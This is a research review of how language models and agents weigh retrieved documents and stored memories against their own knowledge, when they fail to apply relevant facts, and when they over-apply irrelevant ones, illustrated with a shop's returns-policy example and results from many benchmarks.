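In these experiments, Longpre and colleagues counted a return to the model's original answer as an error, while Yang and colleagues counted following the retrieved text as one. One can argue that each case should be judged separately.

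1. **Retrieval supplies what training lacked.** In 2024 the US Supreme Court ended the Chevron doctrine, under which courts had deferred to federal agencies for four decades. A model trained earlier should follow a document that reports the new rule.
2. **Retrieved text can also be wrong.** A model trained after the ruling should not follow an old memo that still applies Chevron, or a corrupted page.
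3. **The disagreement alone does not show which source is wrong.** In both Chevron cases, the text and the model's memory give opposite answers.
4. **No fixed preference is therefore always right.** Varlamov and colleagues distinguish four cases: both sources are correct, only the memory is, only the text is, or neither is. Always following the text fails when only the memory is correct, always keeping the memory fails when only the text is, and both rules fail when neither is.

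A model that ignores retrieved text has not necessarily made an error. To tell whether it has, an evaluator must know whether the retrieved text or what the model learned in training was correct.

One objection, made by Longpre and colleagues, is that users expect a retrieval system to report what is in its documents. They add that a system's answers are harder to interpret when it ignores the text. A developer can also correct a bad document more easily than a model's parameters. The objection holds for the shop's returns policy, because the policy in force determines the right answer, whatever the model learned about typical policies. It is much weaker for the first animal in orbit, because a page that names Albert II is wrong.

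A second objection is that a fixed preference can be a good default even if it sometimes fails. Six of Yang and colleagues' models answered about 53% of the questions correctly without search and 94.2% with true results, a gain of about 41 points. With plausible false results, they missed about two thirds of the questions they had answered correctly without search, a loss of roughly 35 points. At these rates, search would raise accuracy on average as long as fewer than about half of the results were false.

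This supports deferring to the text when nothing else is known. It also means the high override rates do not measure how often search harms users, because every result in those tests was false. A model that could tell correct results from false ones would do better than either rule, but the small models that Varlamov and colleagues tested came close to always following the tool. Four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters kept their correct answers in only 6.5 to 17.1% of cases where the tool was wrong, and followed the tool in 86.0 to 93.1% of cases where it was correct. A 70-billion-parameter model kept 21% of its correct answers when the tool was wrong.

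### Dates, sources and agreement

*Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) tested whether a date helps models tell a changed policy from an outdated one, using 317 real changes in medicine, law, software and the rules of online platforms. The models were given real documents that had once been correct. When the prompt did not tell the models to trust the documents, the documents overturned 30% of a Llama model's correct answers and 37% of a Qwen model's.

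Telling the models to follow the document if it conflicted with what they had learned in training raised these rates to 66% and 75%. Part of that increase comes from the models following the instruction, so it is weaker evidence of poor judgement than the first figures. The models accepted up-to-date documents in 97 to 100% of trials.

Ahmed and colleagues tested the effect of dates by showing four models the same old document, once with a current date before the rule changed and once with a current date after. The dates alone made little difference. When the prompt also stated when the rule stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched correctly in all 50 cases and Llama-3.1-70B in 47 or 50, depending on the format. The smaller models improved less. For the shop, writing "not valid after 1 January" on the old policy should work better than relying on the model to compare publication dates.

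Search software can also use dates to rank newer documents higher. This lowered the share of overturned answers by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points when the dates were accurate, but wrong dates could favour the outdated document. *HoH* (2025) found that time-aware retrieval methods returned fewer outdated passages but also missed more of the relevant ones.

The source of a passage matters more when it conflicts with another passage than when it conflicts only with the model's memory. In *Whose Facts Win?* (2026), models shown conflicting claims favoured governments over newspapers, and newspapers over individuals and social media users. Yang and colleagues tested six models on false search results that only the model's own memory could contradict. The models repeated the false answer in 75.4% of runs without source labels, 72.4% with a Wikipedia label and 72.0% with a Reddit label. A label rating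 the result's reliability as low reduced this only to 70.3%, even though the prompt told the models to consider the labels.

The number of passages that agree strongly affects the model's answer. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) substituted a different answer in a growing share of the passages for each question. The model gave the substitute answer 9.5% of the time when a quarter of the passages were altered, 48.8% when three quarters were and 68.1% when all were. Relying on the number of passages is sensible if they are independent, but it would favor three copies of the outdated returns policy over the current one.

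Models also respond to things that have no bearing on the truth, such as the order of passages. Xie and colleagues gave models one passage supporting their memory and one contradicting it. Llama 2 7B's memorization ratio was 33.3% when the supporting passage came first and 82.8% when it came second.

If none of this information settles the conflict, the model can report the conflict. Varlamov and colleagues had two annotators judge 100 conflicts, and the annotators generally preferred answers that stated the disagreement to answers that silently chose a source. *AgentAbstain* (2026) sets the same standard for agents and adds that an agent should not carry out an action that depends on the disputed fact. However, the annotators also read 120 responses that the tested models gave to incorrect tool results, and none mentioned the disagreement.

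## Connecting a retrieved fact to the question

A model can find a fact, accept it, repeat it correctly when asked, and still fail to use it in answering the next request. Suppose the shop's agent has read the current returns policy and, when a customer asks about opened audio goods, correctly replies that the shop exchanges them but does not refund them. Another customer then writes, "I can't decide between two pairs of headphones. Can I order both, try them at home and return one?" The agent says yes, within 30 days. But the customer has to open the boxes to try the headphones, so the shop would exchange the returned pair but not refund it.

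An application failure occurs when the right answer depends on a rule that the request does not mention, and the model does not apply it even though the rule is stated plainly in the context.

### Extracting, combining and applying

Using a document can take three steps, and a model can fail at any of them.

- Extracting a fact means finding it in the text and being able to state it. The agent has to get from several pages of policy to the rule on opened audio goods.
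- Combining facts means drawing a conclusion that no single one of them contains. The agent has to put together the purchase date, today's date and the 30-day limit to work out whether a customer is in time. If the model has the facts and combines them wrongly, researchers call the error a composition failure.
- Applying a fact means letting it shape the answer to a request that does not mention it. The agent has to notice that trying headphones at home triggers the exception.

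A direct question mostly tests extraction, because it specifies what to look for. The low rate of utilization failures on LoCoMo, 4 to 8% of questions, is therefore weak evidence of how well models apply retrieved facts. *Locomo-Plus* (2026) describes the original benchmark as mainly a test of explicit recall, and uses requests that do not resemble the earlier remarks they depend on.

### Recalling a preference and acting on it

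In *Know It, Act on It*, Feng, Ma and Chersoni (2026) tested recall and use of the same facts. They built chat histories of about 30,000 tokens for 50 invented users and picked 20 preferences per user. These "preferences" included health conditions and feelings as well as tastes. Each of the 1,000 preferences appeared in three versions, in which the user stated it directly ("every spring I get hay fever"), mentioned it in passing while asking for help with an email, or only left clues, such as asking for tablets that would not cause sleepiness.

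Each preference then had two tests, in separate sessions. The Know test was a direct question about the preference, such as "Do I have any seasonal allergies?" The Act test was a request that the preference should affect, such as to suggest a place and a packing list for a spring picnic. GPT-5 judged both. For the Act test, it compared the answer with one the tested model had written without any history, and passed the answer only if it seemed to take the preference into account. Without the histories, the models passed at most 2.7% of the Know tests, so guessing explains very little of the recall.

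The utilization rate is the share of recalled preferences that the system also used:

*U* = *N*(Know passed, Act passed) / (*N*(Know passed, Act passed) + *N*(Know passed, Act failed)).

Feng and colleagues tested four models that read the whole history and twelve systems that combined GPT-4o mini with some form of search or memory. One of the twelve, Mem0, uses a model to extract short facts from each conversation, stores them, and retrieves the ones that seem relevant to a request. Mem0 recalled 977 of 1,000 directly stated preferences but failed to use 273 of those, so *U* = 704 / 977, or 72%.

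| How the user conveyed the preference | GPT-4o mini: recalled | of those, used | With Mem0: recalled | of those, used | Claude Sonnet 4.6: recalled | of those, used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated it directly | 83.7% | 20% | 97.7% | 72% | 99.3% | 82% |
| Mentioned it in passing | 9.1% | 12% | 30.9% | 46% | 49.0% | 51% |
| Only left clues | 11.3% | 17% | 52.3% | 46% | 80.4% | 62% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best system, used about two-thirds of what it recalled, averaged across the three rows. The 82% in the top row is the closer comparison for a shop's policy, which states its rules directly.

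Adding the memory system Mem0 raised GPT-4o mini's average utilization rate from 16.3% to 54.6%. Feng and colleagues suggest that Mem0 presents information in a form the model can use more easily. Mem0 also replaces 30,000 tokens of conversation with a few short facts, so the shorter context could explain some of the gain.

On average, the systems built on GPT-4o mini had the lowest utilization rate for health facts and the second lowest for emotional ones. Mem0 used 44.8% of the health facts it recalled and 37.9% of the emotional ones, compared with 55 to 64% for other kinds. Feng and colleagues consider this a safety risk, because ignoring an allergy does more harm than ignoring a hobby. Claude Sonnet 4.6, however, used about 71% of both health and emotional facts, more than of any other kind.

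### Why recall does not prove that the model had the fact

A system that passes the Know test may still fail to retrieve the fact during the Act test, because it searches its memory again with different words. For example, a stored note about hay fever resembles the question "Do I have any seasonal allergies?" but not a request for picnic ideas.

*Keep It InMind* (2026) measures this effect with facts that are essential to a request but do not resemble it. For example, a user's cat matters when they ask for flowers, because lilies are poisonous to cats. The mismatch cut the leading memory systems' score from 84.0% to 16.0%, although they could recall the same facts up to 100% of the time when asked for them.

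Similarity search works better when the earlier remark and the later request share a topic. *The Price of Scale in Proactive Memory Recall* (2026) studies conversations in which a user sets a constraint and later makes a harmless-looking request that should prompt the assistant to recall it. Among the user's earlier messages, the constraint was the closest match to the request in 71% of cases about logical consistency, but only 13% of cases that required tracking a changing situation.

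A gap between knowing a fact and using it can be partly a retrieval failure. *We Are What We Remember* (2026), which tests memory for fictional characters in long dialogues, found a gap of 20.1 percentage points even for the best memory system. In 36 of the 100 failed answers inspected, the model had not received the needed fact.

Feng and colleagues separated the causes by rerunning all 722 cases in which Mem0 passed the Know test but failed the Act test. They first gave the model the conversation that contained the preference. If the model now passed, they classified the original error as a retrieval failure. If it still failed, they gave it the preference in one plain sentence, such as "This user has a pollen allergy". If the model then passed, they classified the error as a comprehension failure, because the model had not extracted the preference from the conversation. They classified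 any remaining errors as application failures.

| How the user conveyed the preference | Failures | Retrieval | Comprehension | Application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated it directly | 273 | 48.7% | 34.8% | 16.5% |
| Mentioned it in passing | 168 | 11.3% | 69.6% | 19.0% |
| Only left clues | 281 | 24.9% | 60.9% | 14.2% |
| All three versions together | 722 | 30.7% | 53.0% | 16.2% |

About 117 cases (16.2%) were application failures. Mem0 recalled 1,809 preferences across the three versions, so in the strict sense it failed to apply about 6.5% of them. GPT-4o mini is an old, small model, and a current one would probably fail less often.

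The three labels are harder to separate than the percentages suggest. Feng and colleagues inferred retrieval failures from the rerun without checking what Mem0 had originally retrieved, so in some of these cases the model may have had the fact among other memories and overlooked it. The comprehension label is also doubtful for directly stated preferences, because a conversation whose main point is "I get hay fever" leaves almost nothing to extract. Putting a single sentence about an allergy next to a picnic request makes the fact easier to find, but it also hints that the allergy matters. If the 95 or so comprehension failures in that row were application failures, the application share would rise from 16% to about 29%.

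### Acting on a value that has changed

The Act test judges written advice, while *When Does Memory Help?* (Mishra and Mishra, 2026) tests whether an agent uses a remembered value in an action. Its benchmark, MERIT, covers customer support, IT operations and personal assistance, and groups sessions into short series. In customer support, for example, a customer and the agent agree on a partial refund in one session, but the customer tells the agent not to issue it yet. In the hardest version, a later session changes the amount. In the last session, the agent must issue the agreed refund without being told the amount, and it passes only if it uses the latest amount. Agents without memory never succeeded, so the value could have come only from memory.

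Mishra and Mishra measure how often agents ignore correct values in their prompts. They select the sessions in which the memory system placed every correct value in the agent's prompt, then use software to search the agent's tool calls for the same strings. If any value is missing, the session counts as ignored. With GPT-4.1 mini as the agent and vector search over earlier sessions as its memory, the correct, latest value was in the prompt in 55 sessions, and the agent acted on it in 30, an ignore rate of 45%.

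This is an upper bound because string matching misses a value that the agent has written differently, such as "15:00" for "3 p.m." One person checked 100 sessions without seeing the software's results and reached the same result in 93. In the other seven, the person judged that the agent had used the value and the software had missed it. If the software made errors at the same rate in the 55 sessions, the agent would have acted on the value in about 34.

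Some of the remaining cases are not application failures either. Vector search returned the old and new values together, with nothing to show which was more recent. The agents averaged the two, asked for clarification, or chose the old one. Contradictory text is not sufficient context when nothing shows which part is in force, so asking was sensible. An agent that had to enter a return deadline in a form would have the same problem with the shop's two returns policies.

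The agents did much better when the memory system resolved the contradiction for them. With vector search, GPT-4.1 mini completed 35 to 70% of the tasks with changed values, depending on the subject area. It completed 70 to 100% with a summary that a model rewrote after every session, and 75 to 100% with a store that overwrote old facts. Full transcripts in chronological order gave 95 to 100%, at a higher cost per task. Combining the overwriting store with vector search did worse than using the store alone, because the search retrieved the old values. Vector search results also varied between runs, with the same model completing 45%, 90% and 75% of the tasks in three repetitions of the customer-support test.

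Mishra and Mishra tested newer models on the customer-support tasks with changed values. Claude Sonnet 5 showed the same pattern, with 75% success for vector search and 100% for the summary, the overwriting store and the full transcripts. Claude Opus 4.8 reached only 75% even with the full transcripts. It quoted the remembered refund amount but declined to pay it without a supervisor's confirmation, saying that the record "traces back only to my own confirmation messages". The refusal is arguably right, because a customer who talks an agent into a higher refund over several sessions could be a fraudster. These tests measured task success, not the ignore rate, so they do not show how often the newer models ignore a value in their context.

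### Combining several facts

Full transcripts solved the problem of changed values. But when a task needed several facts at once, GPT-4.1 mini still ignored some of them in up to half of the sessions, even though the transcripts contained them all. It tended to act on the facts whose wording was closest to the request.

Models combine a few facts easily if all of them are in the prompt. *ImplicitHop* (2026) tests chains of linked facts taken from Wikidata. Every model completed all the two-step chains when the facts were in the prompt, but only 37 to 64% when it had to recall the facts from training. Longer chains were much harder, even with the facts in the prompt. The model Kimi completed 99% of three-step chains, 81% of four-step, 58% of five-step and 29% of six-step. Most questions about a returns policy need two or three steps, and a strong model should rarely fail on chains that short.

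Models have difficulty inferring what the facts mean together. *When Verification Fails* (2026) tested eight models on scientific claims that the evidence could not support. The models still made many errors when given a list of the relevant observations. Adding explanations of how the observations fit together helped, and adding the conclusion brought accuracy close to its maximum on two of the three sets of claims. The last result is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model that has the conclusion only needs to compare it with the claim.

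*When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (Astaraki, Arshi Saloot et al., 2026) tests how well 11 models combine retrieved facts in a full retrieval system, using 1,186 chemistry questions that each need one to four facts. In one example, the question described one group of compounds that influence a catalyst and asked for another. A retrieved sentence named both groups, but a model answered with the one the question had already described.

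They report that 87.3% of wrong answers were composition failures. The figure needs care:

- It is a share of wrong answers. The models answered about 81% of the questions correctly, so composition failures affected roughly one question in six.
- A wrong answer counts if the correct name or claim appeared in the retrieved text at any step. The text may have lacked the other facts that would have shown which name was correct.
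- Another language model made the judgment, with the expected answer in front of it.

The figure falls to 58.6% with the added requirement that the system retrieved something on every fact in the chain. This is a fairer estimate of how often combining the facts was the problem, although a passage can mention the right substance without containing the needed fact.

Other evidence suggests that search is the larger problem for multi-hop questions. In *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026), a search that returned ten passages found at least one of the needed facts for 82% of questions, but all of them for only 19%. Some questions may have been answerable without every fact the annotators marked, so the 19% may understate how often the search found enough.

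### Why stepwise retrieval can beat complete evidence

Astaraki and colleagues also compared three ways of answering. The models averaged 37.2% correct with no documents and 69.1% when given exactly the passages from which each question was written. They did best, at 80.9%, with a stepwise method, even though they had to find the evidence themselves. In this method, the model searches, writes a partial answer, uses it to choose the next search, and stops after at most five rounds.

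Stepwise search can find passages that a single search would miss. In an example from *Verification Without Sufficiency* (2026), the answer is in a passage titled "Shirley Temple", a name that doesn't appear in the question. But this cannot explain any advantage of stepwise search over giving the model the complete evidence, because then no search is necessary.

Nor was the complete evidence too long to read. The passages averaged 188 tokens, so even a four-step question came with only about 750.

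Most of the stepwise method's advantage came from letting the models reason before answering. With the complete evidence, GPT-4o wrote 10 tokens on average, little more than the answer itself. The stepwise method made it write queries and partial answers along the way. Astaraki and colleagues tested this explanation by giving three models the same complete evidence and telling them to reason step by step before answering.

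| Model | Complete evidence | Complete evidence, reasoning first | Stepwise retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.3% | 78.1% | 82.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 68.1% | 81.5% | 84.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking | 73.3% | 83.2% | 86.1% |

For GPT-4o, reasoning accounts for 21.8 of the 25.6 points. Stepwise retrieval adds the remaining three or four points in each row. Astaraki and colleagues attribute this gain to the order in which the evidence arrives, since the model deals with one part of the question at a time and can correct an early mistake. The stepwise method also searches the whole collection, retrieving up to ten passages per round, and may find helpful background that the supplied passages lack. The experiment does not separate these two explanations.

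With stepwise retrieval, models also got some questions wrong that they had answered correctly with the complete evidence. Mistral Large gained correct answers on about 14% of the questions and lost them on about 11%, a net gain of only 2.7 points. The study covers a single chemistry dataset, and its models date from 2024 and 2025.

### Gathering evidence and then acting

An unsupported decision can do more damage when an agent issues a refund than when it answers a question. To find where such decisions go wrong, Lin, Cao and colleagues built a benchmark of 656 tasks in areas such as customer service, finance and healthcare (*From Evidence to Action*, 2026). They paired each of five models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, with two kinds of agent software.

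An evidence ledger records which fact the agent established, from which tool result, and about which item. Before refunding a duplicate charge, for example, an agent must establish that the charge is a duplicate, that the shop's rules allow a refund, and what the amount is. If it looks up a different charge with the same amount, the ledger does not count the amount as established. The refund may be correct, but the agent had no support for it when it acted. Software checks the ledger against each task's requirements, without a model as judge.

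Lin and colleagues found that agents rarely chose the wrong action after collecting all the evidence. In tasks with a single action, the agents that acted only after completing the evidence got everything right 93 to 100% of the time in nine of the ten pairings and 83.3% in the tenth. Most problems arose while agents were still collecting evidence. In 37 to 67% of the runs with an attempted action, the agent made the attempt before the evidence was complete. In tasks where the correct outcome was to investigate and do nothing, the agents stopped before finishing the investigation in 22 to 63% of runs.

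The high success rates are slightly inflated because they exclude agents that gathered all the evidence but never acted. They also come from tasks in which the request names the action, so the agent knows what kind of evidence to look for. The customer who wants to try two pairs of headphones doesn't name the action, so the agent lacks that clue.

Lin and colleagues then made one decisive record unavailable in 43 tasks and retested three of the pairings. The agents still acted in about half of the runs (20 to 23 out of 43). When the person making the request claimed to have checked the missing record and found it satisfactory, the agents acted in only 6 to 10. They seem to have treated the unsupported claim as a warning, but not the missing record itself.

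### Who decides that a fact should have mattered

All these failure rates depend on someone's judgment of how the model should have used a fact, and that judgment can be wrong. In one of Feng and colleagues' tests, a user who enjoys virtual-reality games asks how to spend $600 on a gaming set-up for a small flat. An answer that recommends a better monitor and a comfortable chair fails because it does not reflect the preference, though many players would call it good advice. In one of Astaraki and colleagues' composition failures, the expected field of study was uranium chemistry and the model answered actinide chemistry, the study of the group of elements that includes uranium. The auditor marked this wrong, although the retrieved text contained both terms.

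An agent can be right not to use a retrieved fact. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) defines proper use of a memory to include restricting it to the conditions it fits, or rejecting it in favour of better evidence. Other benchmarks count using an irrelevant preference as an error.

High agreement among judges resolves only part of this objection. GPT-5's verdicts on the Act test agreed well with human raters' (a kappa above 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level). When Feng and colleagues hid from the judge which answer came from the system with memory, 95% of the verdicts stayed the same. But the judge's task was to decide whether the answer reflected the preference, not whether it should have. GPT-5 also wrote the test requests, under instructions to make the preference matter.

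Fixed rules like those of MERIT and the evidence ledger remove the judge from the scoring, but whoever writes the rules has to make the same decision. Lin and colleagues tested their rules by having two annotators work out the requirements for 120 tasks before seeing the official ones. The annotators agreed on whether a requirement was necessary in 93% of cases. This supports the rules for refunds and records, where policies state what must be true before an action. Such agreement would be harder to get on whether a love of virtual reality should influence the choice of a monitor.

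The objection therefore weakens absolute figures, such as the two-thirds of recalled preferences that the best system used, more than it weakens comparisons under the same judge. GPT-4o mini was tested on the same requests and by the same standard with and without Mem0, and its rate more than tripled. The objection is weakest when ignoring the fact makes the answer plainly wrong, as when an agent recommends a dish with crushed peanuts to a user with a peanut allergy, or promises a refund on headphones that the customer will have to open.

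## Leaving out retrieved information that does not bear on the question

The opposite of an application failure is using a fact that is irrelevant to the request. For example, the shop's agent might recite the returns policy to a customer who asks how long the battery lasts.

Indiscriminate injection means putting retrieved text into every prompt, or working every retrieved fact into the answer, whether or not it bears on the question. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how assistants such as ChatGPT usually add a fixed list of facts about the user to the start of each conversation. A note that the user is vegetarian helps when they ask for a recipe, but it is still in the prompt when they ask about a tax return. Most of the recent experiments on this failure use such stored facts about users.

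### Sharing a topic and changing the answer

One way to check whether a passage bears on a question is to remove it and see whether the right answer changes. The returns policy and the question about battery life are both about headphones, but removing the policy doesn't change how long the battery lasts. The exception for opened audio goods does affect the answer to a request to try two pairs at home, even though the two share few words.

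Similarity search can't distinguish information that bears on the question from information that doesn't. Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, give the example of a user who asks for audio to fall asleep to. The memory system finds a stored liking for music with a strong rhythm, and the assistant recommends fast tracks. A memory can also be true of the user but wrong for the decision. In a case from *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), an agent applies one user's taste for quick decisions to a decision that other people share. An assistant can even drop information the user needs for a decision because it applies a stored wish for brevity to an unrelated question, a problem examined in *Remembered as Brief* (2026).

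Whether a retrieved fact bears on the question is sometimes open to dispute. Suppose a customer asks which of two pairs of headphones sounds better. The rule on opened audio goods doesn't affect the sound, but the customer can't compare the two at home without opening the boxes. A careful shop assistant might therefore mention the rule, and some customers would be grateful while others would find it irrelevant. Most benchmarks leave out such cases, but *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asks users to judge answers that use memory in different ways, instead of fixing a rule in advance.

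### Preferences in formal letters

Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *BenchPreS*, tested whether models apply stored preferences only where they fit. They invented ten users and gave each a profile of 152 attributes. For each user, the model wrote 39 messages to people such as a tax official, a landlord or a doctor. On average, 1.7 of the user's preferences suited each message and 3.3 did not. One user liked sarcasm, the format of a school newsletter and the nickname "Joker", none of which belongs in a letter for an immigration interview.

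A judge model checked which preferences each message followed. This gave two measures:

- the appropriate application rate, the share of suitable preferences that the model applied;
- the misapplication rate, the share of unsuitable preferences that it applied anyway.

The score is the first rate minus the second, so a perfect model scores 100. A model that applies every preference or none scores 0. Yoon and colleagues also rated how well each message achieved its purpose, from 1 to 5, with and without the preferences in the prompt.

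| Model | Appropriate application minus misapplication | Purpose achieved, without preferences | Purpose achieved, with preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.2 | 4.86 | 3.75 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 26.5 | 4.73 | 4.73 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 34.9 | 4.64 | 4.18 |
| GPT-5.2 | 46.4 | 4.93 | 4.96 |

Gemini 3 Pro applied unsuitable preferences almost as often as suitable ones, which made its letters worse. All ten models in the study could list every relevant preference when asked, so forgetting does not explain the errors. Models that applied more of the suitable preferences also applied more of the unsuitable ones, and Yoon and colleagues conclude that models treat preferences as general instructions.

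The prompt may have encouraged this with its instruction that memories "should be considered in how a response should be constructed". Yoon and colleagues tried adding two sentences, an instruction to include only preferences appropriate for the task and "Suppress any preferences that would violate the norms or expectations of the task." Misapplication fell in every model they tested, though by widely varying amounts, and appropriate application fell only slightly.

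Without the added sentences, models misapplied more preferences when they reasoned first. In a typical failure, the model treated the preferences as a checklist and ticked off sarcasm and the newsletter format. With the added sentences, models that reasoned first misapplied fewer preferences than those that didn't, and applied more of the suitable ones.

The scores cover only clear cases. Three of the researchers labelled the preferences independently and kept only those they all agreed on, which removed 5.7%. They also dropped situations where opinions on tone differ, such as negotiating with an ex-partner. Low scores therefore reflect errors that few people would defend, but a good score is little evidence that a model can handle less clear cases, such as the customer comparing headphones.

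### Too much use and too little

*MemCalib* (Cao, Zhao et al., 2026) tested newer models and counted errors where a memory had too much or too little influence on the answer. The study split the memories in each prompt into single statements and labeled each by how much it should influence the answer: not at all, by supporting one part, or by determining a main conclusion. A judge model then compared the actual influence with the target on 1,500 requests about health, coding and everyday matters.

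| Model | Overused at least one statement | Underused at least one statement | Used every statement as intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 53.3% | 35.8% | 28.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 65.4% | 37.9% | 19.1% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 68.7% | 31.6% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 80.2% | 31.1% | 12.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50.2% | 61.6% | 15.3% |

These rates may look worse than the behaviour feels to a user, because one slip among many statements counts against the whole answer. The models also ran without extended reasoning, and language models wrote the target labels. The judge seems reliable, since it agreed with a human annotator on 96.7% of 150 sampled statements.

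Of the nine models tested, only Qwen3-8B underused memory more than it overused it. Cao and colleagues suggest that each model generally tends to trust or distrust memory and does not weigh each statement against the request.

This tendency explains why scores on tests of use and tests of restraint move in opposite directions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the shop tests its agent on 100 requests where the returns policy matters and 100 where it doesn't. The agent mentions the policy in 90 of the first group and 60 of the second. After the shop adds an instruction to mention the policy only if necessary, the counts fall to 60 and 30. The agent now scores 30 points better on restraint and 30 points worse on use, but it is no better at telling the two kinds of request apart, because the gap between the groups is still 30.

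An agent that worked every stored preference into every answer would pass the Act test described earlier, and one that ignored its memory would pass any test of leaving out irrelevant information. A developer therefore has to measure two abilities on the same model. Researchers use "faithfulness" for the ability to follow relevant retrieved text and "robustness" for the ability to keep a correct answer when the text is irrelevant.

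Training can also reduce one kind of error while increasing the other, which Cao and colleagues call the "calibration seesaw". This happened on at least one of three models with every standard training method they tried. Their own method, which uses separate rewards and penalties for the two kinds of error, reduced both on all three models. It raised the share of requests on which Qwen3-8B used every statement as intended from 15.3% to 67.9%.

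Comparisons between existing models also show that the trade-off is avoidable. Pulipaka and colleagues tested 18 models on 200 requests where memories from another part of the user's life should play no role, and on 100 where a memory was needed. Claude Opus 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B let irrelevant memories into their answers at almost the same rate (18.0% and 17.5%), but Llama failed to use the needed memory properly 55% of the time, compared with 2% for Claude. Across all 18 models, the two failure rates were only weakly related (a correlation of −0.38).

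The median model failed on 53% of the requests with irrelevant memories. This does not estimate how often the failure happens in ordinary use, because Pulipaka and colleagues used software to search for requests that provoked it and counted a request as failed if any of three answers went wrong. If the three answers were independent, a model that failed in 22% of them would also fail on 53% of requests.

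### Medical questions with retrieved abstracts

The evidence so far concerns facts about users, but Rahat, Safowan and colleagues studied retrieved documents in *Noise, Distraction, and Mitigation* (ICAIIC 2026). They tested a medical model with 8 billion parameters on 500 questions from PubMedQA, a set of research questions answered "yes", "no" or "maybe". A vector search supplied abstracts from a collection of 61,249.

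| Evidence in the prompt | Original prompt | Revised prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | not tested |
| 1 retrieved abstract | 42.6% | 54.0% |
| 5 retrieved abstracts | 20.8% | 59.6% |
| 8 retrieved abstracts | 17.6% | not tested |
| Gold evidence | 68.8% | not tested |

Rahat and colleagues examined the 165 questions that the model answered correctly when given the gold evidence but wrongly when given one retrieved abstract. In 41.8% of them, the abstract was on topic but did not answer the question. In 37.6%, it contradicted the correct answer. It was irrelevant in 13.9%, and in the remaining 6.7% the model gave no readable answer.

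These 165 cases show a loss only relative to the gold evidence, not relative to the model answering without retrieval. One retrieved abstract raised accuracy from 27.0% to 42.6%. Some of the errors are also reasonable answers given poor evidence. For example, when asked whether everyday activities predict dementia within one to two years, the model received a study of people's current abilities and answered "maybe". The expected answer was "yes", but the abstract did not support that answer.

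Much of the drop in accuracy with more abstracts came from replies that could not be read as "yes", "no" or "maybe". These made up 59.6% of replies with eight abstracts and 26.2% with none. Among the readable replies, the model was right about 44% of the time with eight abstracts and 37% with none.

The revised prompt introduced a medical question with several passages, some of which might be irrelevant, ambiguous or contradictory, and then gave these instructions:

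- "Use only the evidence that directly supports the correct answer", and ignore distracting information.
- Answer "maybe" if the correct answer is unclear or the evidence conflicts.
- Reply with exactly one token: yes, no or maybe.

Three short worked examples followed. The answer was "yes" when a treatment was reported to improve an outcome, "maybe" when findings were mixed, and "no" when there was a consistent lack of association.

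With five abstracts, this prompt raised accuracy from 20.8% to 59.6%, 32.6 points above the score without retrieval. It is hard to say how much of that gain came from ignoring distracting passages, because the rule about one-token replies and the worked examples probably fixed many unreadable answers. The first instruction is also circular, since a model cannot pick out the evidence for the correct answer before it knows the answer. Rahat and colleagues never ran the revised prompt without abstracts, so the 59.6% can't be attributed to retrieval.

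The reported score is only a few points higher than a program would get by always answering "yes", because about 55% of PubMedQA's labelled questions have that answer. Rahat and colleagues also refined the prompt after studying errors on the same 500 questions, and they report no test on new ones. The study is good evidence that a small model's output can deteriorate badly when several abstracts fill the prompt, but weaker evidence that an instruction made it select among them.

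### Tutorials for computer tasks

Retrieved text of uneven quality can still help a great deal. *R-WoM* (Mei, Guo and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that operate websites and desktop programs. Before the agent acts, a language model uses retrieved tutorials to simulate what each possible action would lead to. On parts of two benchmarks of such tasks, this method improved on competing ones by up to 23.4% and 16.3% in relative terms.

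In a preliminary test, three models wrote complete plans for tasks, and a judge compared the plans with procedures from the tutorials. The plans matched 50 to 65% of the time without retrieval and 85 to 95% of the time with it. Part of this gain arose because the judge's reference came from the same kind of text that the models received. No model did worse with retrieval. The models knew in general how computers work, but they lacked details that the tutorials supplied, such as where a particular program keeps its menus.

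Mei and colleagues found that a search for "fork chatgpt" could return general tutorials on copying software projects instead of instructions for the application at hand. They therefore had a model rewrite the query and rank the results again before the tutorials reached the simulation. Their gains show that selected tutorials help, but not that irrelevant ones are harmless.

### Where to select

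Software can select the relevant text before it enters the prompt, or the model can select it afterwards. Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches on the *PersistBench* requests in *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*. The table gives averages over seven models.

| Method | Irrelevant memory affected the answer | Failed to use a needed memory |
|---|---|---|
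| All memories in one list | 56.2% | 23.3% |
| Only memories above a similarity threshold | 24.4% | 71.3% |
| All memories, under headings such as health or finance | about 47% | 20.7% |
| All memories, with an instruction to ignore them unless clearly necessary | 28.1% | 31.6% |
| Headings and instruction together | 25.4% | 30.7% |

The threshold and the instruction reduced the influence of irrelevant memories by similar amounts, but the threshold also reduced useful memory by 48 points, compared with only about 8 for the instruction. The models were much better than the similarity score at identifying which memories mattered, because a needed memory may not resemble the request, as with the allergy and the picnic.

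Retrieval by similarity can also return irrelevant memories. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) includes "baiting" questions, which sound related to something the user has said but are not about the user. Memory systems returned memories that closely resembled these questions, and GPT-4o mini's score for avoiding unnecessary personal references fell from 99.6 out of 100 without memory to 59.0 with plain vector search, and to between 37 and 46 with three more elaborate memory systems.

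A second language model can do the filtering instead. *PATH-Bench* (2026) includes a prompt that tells a model to keep, ignore or summarise each memory before it enters the context. In Pulipaka and colleagues' test, such a filter lowered the influence of irrelevant memories from 50% to 31% but raised failures to use needed ones from 19% to 27%. This is a much better trade-off than a similarity threshold gives, but not clearly better than the simple instruction that Hannoon and colleagues tested.

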